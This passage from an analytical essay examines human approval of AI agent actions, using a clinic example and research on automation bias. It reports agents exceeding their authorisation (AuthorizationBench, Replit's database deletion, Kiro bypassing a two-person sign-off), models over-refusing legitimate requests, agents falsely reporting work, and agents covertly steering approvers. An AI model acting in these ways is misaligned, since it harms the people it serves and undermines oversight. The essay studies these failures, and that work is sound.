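Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Players of an online game about approving agents' commands missed one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, while Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven. Approvers cannot simply report their own h either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that 36 people overseeing agents were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks.

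It is also important to measure h and w together. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on dangerous tasks and on harmless versions of the same tasks. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 8.8% of the harmless versions. Its h was above zero, but it was no more responsive to the relevant reasons than an approver that blocks commands at random. The formula can still favour such an approver if L is large enough, because refusing actions at random prevents some harm, but forbidding the action would then be better.

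The other quantities are disputable too. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing different kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Risk rules have the same problem, since they also need q and L, but the new rule adds two more estimates that can be wrong.

### When the agent and the approver miss the same problem

The manager's h is her chance of catching the problems that the agent misses, which may be the hardest ones. Suppose that of 100 bad releases, 90 have an obvious problem and 10 have a subtle one, such as a stranger's test result on page 40. The agent stops all 90 obvious cases and misses the 10 subtle ones. The manager would catch 95% of the obvious problems but only 5% of the subtle ones, so h is 5%.

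If the clinic tested her on all 100 cases, she would catch 86, and her approval would seem to be worth $4.30 per release. But she will see only the 10 subtle cases, where h is 5% and her approval is worth $0.25. The clinic should therefore test her on cases that the agent has failed to stop.

The same thing happens when a model checks its own work. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents harmful tasks on a computer and separately asked the same models whether each task should go ahead. One model, with its reasoning switched off, would have stopped 277 of all 450 tasks (62%) and 189 of the 354 it carried out (53%). This check would have prevented many of the harmful actions, but a smaller share than the overall rate suggests. An approver with different information, like the manager who opens the post, is more likely to catch what the agent missed.

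### An agent that misjudges its own competence

An agent that asks when it is unsure can spare its principal many unnecessary requests, provided it is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. After a robot fails at something, it can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person one question first. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares the expected costs of these two choices. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

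A robot that is right 40% of the time but believes it is right 80% of the time will therefore act, expecting a cost of 3.0 but incurring 7.0. Any better methods of diagnosis are irrelevant to the decision if this robot doesn't have them. The clinic should estimate *a* from its agent's record on each kind of action, not from the agent's stated confidence.

### A poor approver or a poor request?

If an organisation gives its reviewers nine seconds per request, their approval will be nearly worthless, and the rule then has the awkward implication that the organisation should stop asking for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that developers and organisations should give the needs of the people overseeing agents as much weight as the agents' capabilities. On this view, a low h shows that the approver needs more support, and removing her would make the problem worse.

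*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to treat h as a fixed fact about the approver. It compared several kinds of approval request in a study with 80 volunteers. With a conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of unsafe actions. When the request also quoted the user's original instructions and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, a different group refused 76%. Wrong refusals rose from 8% to 14%, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

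If these rates held for the file releases, where the expected loss is $5, the benefit of each request would rise from $2.25 to $3.79. At $40 an hour, the manager's extra time would cost about $0.19. The better request would then be an improvement as long as a wrongly refused release costs the clinic less than about $23. However, half of the actions in the study were unsafe, and people who see a problem once in 10,000 requests would probably behave differently.

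The principal should therefore apply the rule to the best form of review it can provide before dropping a request because h is low. Otherwise, the most serious problems may go unreviewed. Park and colleagues proposed a ranking that left answers unreviewed whenever they overstated the scope of their evidence, because such errors were hard to fix. Yet the researchers had rated these errors as more serious than wrong numbers.

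Dropping a useless approval request also leaves the risk of bad releases in place. If the manager's glance at each file is worth only $0.25, the clinic loses little by dropping it, but bad releases will still cost an expected $5 per file, or $5,000 a year. The clinic could spend much of that amount on a check that works.

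## Do current AI agents respond to the reasons that matter?

To handle the insurer's request well, an agent has to notice that the insurer asked about one visit and then leave out the rest of the file. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls the first ability analytical competence and the second practical competence. He admits that his research group has mostly tested the first. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence about what models can recognise in a written case, but less about how agents act on what they recognise.

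### Recognising reasons in a written case

A model that recognises what matters in a case should still recognise it when someone adds details that don't matter. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, using 1,000 short moral cases in settings from family life to public institutions. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an unrelated chat history.

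Kilov and colleagues scored each pair of lists for similarity in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model, which they included to check that the measure could detect failure, scored about that low in several conditions.

The lower scores for unrelated cases make it unlikely that a model did well on this test by giving the same generic list every time. A more serious limit is that the test changes only things that should make no difference. The clinic also needs its agent to respond to relevant changes, such as a patient withdrawing her consent, and a model that ignores irrelevant ones may be unable to do that.

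Another study of distractions, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), reached a less favourable result. It found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity, according to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because a model could list the same considerations with and without the distraction but weigh them differently. For example, the clinic's agent might always mention the patient's privacy but give it less weight after reading a sad email.

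Zhu and Lazar tested how many of an expert's considerations a model can identify. They reanalysed *MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas with marking schemes in which philosophers list what a good analysis should cover. Leading models' essays had earned only about 60–75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the marking schemes. On 100 dilemmas, the schemes by three large models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had included.

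Four much smaller models did nearly as well, at 81.2% to 86.2%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. But the task may not distinguish a model that understands a dilemma from one that can list many things people usually care about. The gap was much wider on the essays, where the large models scored around 70% on these dilemmas and the small ones around 55%. An agent's work is more like writing the essays, because nobody asks the agent to list every consideration before it acts, for example before it sends a file.

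Zhu and Lazar think models lost many of the marks because the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. After they had 44% of the criteria rewritten in more general terms, the average essay score across 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. But AI models proposed and reviewed the new wording, and more general criteria are easier to satisfy.

### Looking for a pattern

A model that understands reasons should respond to them in an understandable pattern. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences follow such a pattern. If a model prefers A to B, it should prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took 100 statements, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements.

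A model passed a series of seven comparisons if its preference for the statement never fell as the statement improved. Across 16 combinations of model and setting, pass rates averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They did not reliably use this ability when comparing the statement with something else.

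The pass rate is a rough measure. One small dip fails a whole series, and about 77% of the series showed a statistically reliable trend. But a model that never chose the statement, however good the statement became, would also pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on scored highest, but only 58.0% of its series showed a reliable trend.

Letting a model reason first raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models, with the largest gain in the smallest model (from 25.3% to 58.2%), but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about personal freedom and religion. The clinic's manager therefore can't assume that an agent that holds back a slightly excessive file will also hold back a grossly excessive one, and she would have to test both.

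### Recognising a reason and ignoring it

The *SEAM* study found that a model can recognise that a task is harmful and still carry it out. When asked separately, one model rejected about half of the harmful tasks it had carried out. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, looked for a similar gap in models that refuse too much. They wrote 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair, but in the other cases the rule was unjust, absurd, imposed without authority or unfairly applied, or the user had a good case for an exception. The 18 model configurations tested refused 75.4% of the requests in which the rule did not deserve compliance, counting sympathetic replies that gave no practical help as refusals. They refused 59.6% of such requests even when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

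The reasons made some difference, since the models helped with 24.6% of requests involving a defective rule or a good exception and only 4.2% of those involving fair rules. The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the first group, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that this reasoning doesn't determine whether they refuse.

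The numbers don't quite establish this, though it may be right. The AI judge counted a model as discussing the question even if the model decided that the rule was sound, and it found such discussions more often than human reviewers did. A model also has only the user's word that, say, the landlord changed the rule after she moved in.

Making a model more willing to help doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. Grok-4, the most willing, helped with 58.0% of the requests it should have helped with, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules.

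### Acting beyond what the principal authorised

The most direct evidence about action comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces AuthorizationBench, a set of tasks for measuring overreach. The researchers varied 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, including healthcare, finance and office work. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. In one, a user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there from the user's account. An agent posted sensitive code in a reply, then reported the correct fix.

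The test environment allowed such actions, just as the clinic's password allows deletion, but the agent could always finish its task without them. Each task also put the agent under some pressure. Sometimes the pressure was malicious, such as a forged approval, but more often it was ordinary: a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the task, an approved procedure that took longer than a shortcut, or someone without authority who called the extra step reasonable.

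Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the programs that run a model and its tools). Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. It was nearly the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task, so completion did not indicate that the agent had stayed within bounds.

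| Comparison | Rates of overreach | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | The same tasks at both levels |
| With or without direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% | 91 matched pairs of tasks |
| Malicious or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | 87 matched pairs of tasks |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | Agents chose whether to ask |

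The harm comparison is the closest of these to the philosophers' test of changing only the reasons. The unauthorised action was the same in each pair, but in one version it would directly cause harm, such as exposing private information or losing money, which gave the agent an extra reason to hold back. The 2.9-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly overreached less when the action was harmful.

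These results give little evidence that an agent takes more care when the possible loss is larger. When the clinic applies the decision rule, it therefore shouldn't assume a higher value of *a*, the agent's chance of holding back, for its most serious releases unless it has tested the agent on them.

The averages for reasoning effort hide opposite effects in two models. More reasoning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%. The result for ordinary pressure (p = 0.002) is a reason not to treat overreach mainly as a security problem, since an agent that reads only honest messages from colleagues can still do more than anyone asked.

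Zhang and colleagues designed every task to include some temptation, so their figure doesn't mean that the clinic's agent would overreach in a fifth of its work. The figure may also be too low for these tasks, because they counted only actions they had specified in advance. A run without overreach doesn't always show an agent responding to a reason, since an agent that never thinks of posting on the forum will stay within its instructions anyway. One could test whether agents recognise the reason by adding versions in which the user has allowed the post, and seeing whether the agent then makes it when it would help.

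Overreach also seems to cluster on particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. The agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of the agent-task combinations. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would have been about 47%. So an agent that overreaches on a task will probably do it again. A few trial runs on the clinic's own kinds of work could therefore show the manager failures that a good average on other people's tasks would hide.

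### Would more asking have helped?

In 31.8% of AuthorizationBench runs, the agent asked the user something before finishing, and these runs had less overreach. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work. But the agents decided for themselves when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. An agent that notices that a forum post might be a problem may be more likely to ask about it and less likely to make it, even if nobody replies. The boundary may also be easier to see in some tasks than in others, and adjusting for the area of work wouldn't remove that difference.

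In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both asked and overreached, it asked only after the first overreach, too late to prevent it. The agent overreached in about 5% of the runs in which a question came first. Counting only these runs would make asking look far more effective, but the comparison would be unfair because an agent that overreaches at its second step has had hardly any time to ask.

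What the agent asks about must matter too. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3% of its runs, and it overreached in 3 of the 143 runs where it asked, compared with 21% of the runs where it didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort asked in 40% of its runs, but it overreached about as often when it asked (15.3%) as when it didn't (16.8%). If the clinic's agent asks the manager which font to use and then deletes the records of the lawyer's client, it has consulted her without giving her a chance to stop the deletion.

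An experiment could separate these explanations by randomising which runs let the agent contact the user. The simulated user would still differ from a real one, because it had a fixed intention, was scripted to refuse anything unauthorised, and never got tired of questions. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should read the association as a causal benefit until there are studies with real principals.

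Real users complain about agents that ask too little. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. The failures they looked for included exceeding the request, taking consequential actions without approval, and falsely claiming to have done something. The posts can't show how common such failures are, because people tend to write about unusual or annoying experiences.

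Asking too often is a problem too, because it takes up a person's time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, observe that practitioners often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and approving every step. But an agent that asks too little can take up just as much time. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' study watched most of the agent's actions because it so often departed from the request, and said this took several times longer than doing the work alone.

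Watching for problems may not catch the worst of them. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of possible failures, and the users expected the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice.

An agent's own account of a failure is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 documented incidents, describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent then reported that it had acted without permission. It could state the reason against the deletion afterwards, but it may not have recognised that reason when deciding what to do.

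### Can training make agents more responsive?

If models can tell what they should do more often than they do it, training might close the gap. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several methods on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test that used fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

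These results suggest that learning why a rule exists can carry over to new situations better than practising examples of following it. For example, a clerk who has learned to remove psychiatrists' letters from files for one insurer may not think to do the same for another. If he understands that patients expect those letters to stay private, he doesn't need a new instruction for each insurer.

Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from the team that studies what happens inside the company's models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' earlier finding that some kinds of training carried over to some tests, because poor generalisation can be frequent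 without being universal.

Lazar suspects that training gives a model a fairly consistent character on subjects close to its training material, but that its preferences become chaotic elsewhere. He says his group has not tested this yet. It would fit the finding that models' preferences are more consistent on some subjects than others, but Ajayi and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that people disagree about religion and personal freedom in the texts models learn from.

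Training can also generalize too broadly. Pattison and colleagues think models refuse to help people get around unjust rules partly because developers trained them to refuse harmful requests. Reasoning didn't appear to correct this in GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7% of the requests involving defective rules or good exceptions when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it didn't.

So the clinic should measure *a* again whenever its supplier changes the model. Training on ethical principles is only weak evidence that the model will notice a relative's test results in a patient's file. Researchers could learn more by running AuthorizationBench on a model before and after the kind of training Kutasov and colleagues used.

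### Is any of this responding to reasons?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still deny that any agent has responded to a reason. A language model might have learned what people usually write after a patient withdraws her consent, without treating the withdrawal as a reason not to proceed. Pattison and colleagues cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces "shallow behavioral dispositions" without a genuine capacity to deliberate about norms. Zhu and Lazar discuss a similar argument by Julia Haas and colleagues that current tests often establish moral performance but not moral competence. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models make their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

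Lazar is more optimistic. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and he is increasingly confident that models can already do the first two in individual written cases. A defender of this view could also point out that Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness depends on what a mechanism would do if the reasons were different, not on what it is made of. Unlike a thermometer, which responds to one quantity, an agent can drop the latex gloves because of the nurse's email and hold back a file because of a lawyer's letter that nobody anticipated.

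Passing part of that test isn't enough for responsibility, though. Fischer and Ravizza also require the reasons someone recognises to form an understandable pattern, and in some areas the evidence on models' preferences makes it doubtful that theirs do. On their original account, the person must also see herself as a fair target for resentment and respect. It is hard to say what would count as an AI agent seeing itself that way, beyond producing the right sentences.

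Setting up an approval gate doesn't require settling this dispute. The manager can use test files to find out whether the agent would send a file after the patient had withdrawn her consent. If the manager suspects that the agent merely reacts to the word "consent", she can write a test message in which the patient says she would rather her insurer saw nothing more. People who think the agent understands and those who think it only matches patterns may expect different results, but both can estimate *a* from the same tests.

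The dispute would matter much more if someone proposed that the agent itself should answer to the patient, because the agent might have reasons to give or might only be able to produce a plausible explanation. The clinic doesn't need to settle which is true if a person answers for the agent's work.

### Could an agent reason its way past the gate?

Suppose an insurer needs a patient's file within the hour to approve urgent treatment, and the manager who must approve its release is at lunch. An agent that only follows rules will wait for her, but one that weighs reasons might conclude that the patient's health matters more than the approval requirement and send the file. It might be right. But an agent that is wrong about whether to release a file may well also be wrong about whether the release needs approval, so it could skip approval in the cases the requirement is meant to catch.

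Training agents to be less deferential could make this more likely. Pattison and colleagues list several grounds for breaking a rule, including that it is arbitrary or obsolete, or that urgency justifies an exception. An agent that learns to apply these grounds to a landlord's rules might start applying them to the clinic's rules too. Lazar describes the same connection in reverse, arguing that training models to obey their own rules has made them too eager to enforce compliance by users.

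One reply is that an agent with good judgement would understand why the requirement exists. Joseph Raz called a reason "exclusionary" if it is a reason not to act on one's own assessment of certain other reasons. If a hospital requires two signatures for a dangerous drug, a doctor who is sure of the dose still needs the second. The hospital requires it partly because doctors who are sure are sometimes wrong. An agent that understood this would ask the manager even when it was confident.

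That shows that an agent could weigh reasons and still respect sign-off, but current agents may not. In AuthorizationBench, agents overreached under ordinary pressures, such as when a shortcut would bypass a slower approved procedure or when someone without authority presented an extra action as urgent or caring. The clinic's sign-off requirement therefore shouldn't depend on the agent agreeing with it.

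An agent can bypass a sign-off requirement without rejecting it. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Whatever its reasoning, the agent could not have made the change if it had lacked direct access to live systems. At the clinic, the password for releasing files should be available to the approval step but not to the agent.

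Building an agent that never weighs reasons would not help either, because it would delete the records of the man whose lawyer had written once they reached the rule's ten-year limit. A better arrangement is to let the agent's judgement add restrictions but not remove them. The agent could stop or ask about an action that the standing rules allow, but it could not go ahead without approval on one marked "ask". The patient who needs urgent treatment would have to wait if nobody was available, so the clinic should name a second person who can approve releases while the manager is out.

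The agent would still have some influence over the decision, because it often writes the request that the approver reads. Zhang and colleagues note that the way an agent frames a request may sway a real principal. An agent that has wrongly decided a file is fine to send will probably describe it that way to the manager.

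## Do human approvers respond to reasons, or approve by habit?

When the clinic's agent wrongly decides that a file is fine to send, the manager may be the only person left who could stop it. She is rubber-stamping if she would have approved the file whatever was in it. The test is whether she would have refused if there had been a sufficient reason not to send it. Watching her approve good files cannot settle this, because there was no such reason in those cases.

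Like the clerks, an approver can respond to some reasons and not others. A manager who reads only the insurer's name on each request will respond if the name is wrong, but will approve requests with any other error by habit.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 releases, 10 of which should not go ahead. A careful manager refuses 9 of those 10 and approves everything else, so her approval rate is 99.1%. A manager who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. If her employer complained that she never refused anything, she could refuse nine releases at random. Her rate would then also be 99.1%, but she would still approve almost every bad release.

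The same problem affects the finding that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If about 3% of the commands were objectionable, all of those users could be reviewing carefully. To find out whether they are, a researcher has to know which requests should have been refused, and the easiest way is to plant some objectionable ones.

### From the cockpit to the hospital

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1990s research on how pilots use cockpit computers. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Volunteers with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

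Researchers still distinguish these two errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. The clinic's manager would make an error of omission if she overlooked a stranger's test results because an automated check had raised no alarm. She would make an error of commission if she approved all fifteen years of a patient's records because the agent recommended it.

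In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, they explained both automation bias and complacency by how people allocate attention. On this view, a busy manager shifts her attention from a machine that has been right so far to work that seems to need it more.

Wrong AI advice can strongly affect experts' judgments. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 40 mammogram cases, 12 of which came with a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of the gap may exist because correct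 suggestions helped, but the same paper cites an older study in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help.

Other estimates are much smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. The bias may also apply to advice from humans. Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced people's accuracy under either label. A confident human assistant might mislead the clinic's manager just as easily.

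In trials with language models, doctors sometimes failed to benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither of the later trials found that doctors working with the model automatically did better than the model alone.

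If the doctors in the first trial had simply copied GPT-4, they would have scored about as well as it did. They didn't, so people do not always defer to the model. But an approval gate exists to catch mistakes, and these trials measured overall scores, from which we can't tell how often doctors caught the model's mistakes.

Explaining advice doesn't reliably help people catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem. The manager can easily check the agent's claim that the insurer asked about March by looking at the request, but to check a claim that nothing else in the file is sensitive, she would have to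 read the file.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also planted dangerous requests in a much larger experiment. It published the results in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

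The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
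| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person review the commands that the automated check allowed would have added little protection. The testers blocked only 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers might have done better with most of the other prompts removed, but the experiment did not test that.

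The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. The testers may have grown tired, or they may have learned, correctly, that the prompts were nearly always harmless. Someone who has seen 50 safe commands in a row has good reason to expect another, but if she therefore stops reading, she cannot respond to the one command that is different. Careful testers may also have worked slowly and so met fewer prompts, in which case part of the fall would come from less careful testers making up more of the group later on.

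Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command, whereas a developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more alert than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands, so the results don't show how well either could tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

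Earlier research suggests that the testers' lack of a stake could matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, and the evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find the bias in such experts. Many of the other studies used people from an online marketplace, who earn more by working quickly. However, the radiologists in Dratsch's study were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong advice affected them badly.

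Anthropic's data on real use support the same conclusion as its experiment, but less strongly. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

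In an August 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable if people review rare, serious changes more carefully than the testers read their prompts, but Anthropic has not shown that they do.

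### Why users reject plans more often than prompts

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but there are at least three other explanations.

First, plans may contain more to object to. A plan covers many decisions, any of which a user can dislike, while most commands are routine steps such as listing the files in a folder. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsatisfactory, users who examined both with equal care would produce these rates.

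Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than rejecting a command, which interrupts a task already under way. The agent has not started the work yet, so a user who rejects a plan is often just asking for a better version. The two groups of users may differ too, since people probably ask for a plan when the work is difficult or when they have firm views about how to do it.

A survey of 203 developers makes it less likely that the gap comes only from differences between people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The same person can therefore review the finished code carefully yet approve the commands that produced it with little scrutiny. The survey relied on self-reports, and it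 compared commands with code rather than with plans.

This may be partly because a plan is easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the approval requests in current tools and found that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while most production prompts show a raw command on a single line.

The low rate for prompts probably reflects some inattention, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. The high rate for plans is harder to interpret, because users may be rejecting plans over taste while missing the dangerous ones. The clinic's manager might reject a plan because she dislikes the tone of a letter, but a plan to "send the March records to the insurer" would look fine to her even if a relative's test results were filed under March. Researchers could test how well users catch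 dangerous flaws by planting the same flaw in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

### When the agent has a favourite

An agent can also influence its approver by recommending one option over another. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) is an Anthropic trial of how agents affect experts' judgement calls in research. Pistillo and colleagues report that 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

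What the 86% rate means depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent. If there were two options and the researchers assigned the agent's favourite at random, people would have chosen it about half the time anyway. In that case, the agent's secret assignment often decided the outcome, even though a person made the final choice.

That still isn't quite rubber-stamping. If two experiments are about equally promising, a scientist who runs the one her agent prefers isn't ignoring a sufficient reason to run the other. The trial would show that people were unresponsive to reasons if they followed the agent just as often when its preferred experiment had a serious flaw.

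The result raises a problem for decisions in which the reasons leave more than one option open. If the agent shows the clinic's manager two honest replies to a complaint, she has a real choice only if it presents them evenly. If it describes one as warm and the other as defensive, the agent may in effect have decided what kind of employer the clinic will be, even though she chose and signed the letter. Pistillo and colleagues connect this with an older idea from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, that the person with formal authority over a decision tends to approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes.

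A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require before deciding. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an online experiment with 290 people, comparing a system that recommended an answer with one that helped people assess hypotheses. They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case separately from how much evidence they require before deciding. Overall performance was the same with both systems, but people who received recommendations settled for less evidence, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The kind of mistake matters at an approval gate because letting a bad action through usually does far more harm than refusing a good one.

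### Requests that do not show what will happen

Even an attentive approver cannot respond to a reason she has no way of finding. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make the effects clear. A few involved both.

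One of their examples is a command to build a program. The request looks routine, and the user has approved hundreds like it. But the project depends on software that an attacker has tampered with, so running the command also copies the user's login key and changes her settings. She could not tell this from the text of the command, however carefully she read it. Approving a short command to run a script is similar, because she authorises whatever the script contains.

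Zhong and colleagues collected only reports of failures and weaknesses, so their counts don't measure how often approval works. But in some of the reported cases, paying more attention would not have been enough. The equivalent at the clinic is a request that reads "Send 14 pages to insurer" without listing what the pages are. An earlier experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports this, since participants refused many more unsafe actions when the request explained the combined effect of the agent's steps.

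Supervising an agent can also narrow what a person looks at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people and agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they were supervising an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. The clinic's manager could likewise study the pages the agent proposes to send and never consider the letter it ignored, in which the patient withdrew her consent.

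### Fatigue and loss of skill

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention after too many approval requests. Some people respond by limiting the prompts or turning them off. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

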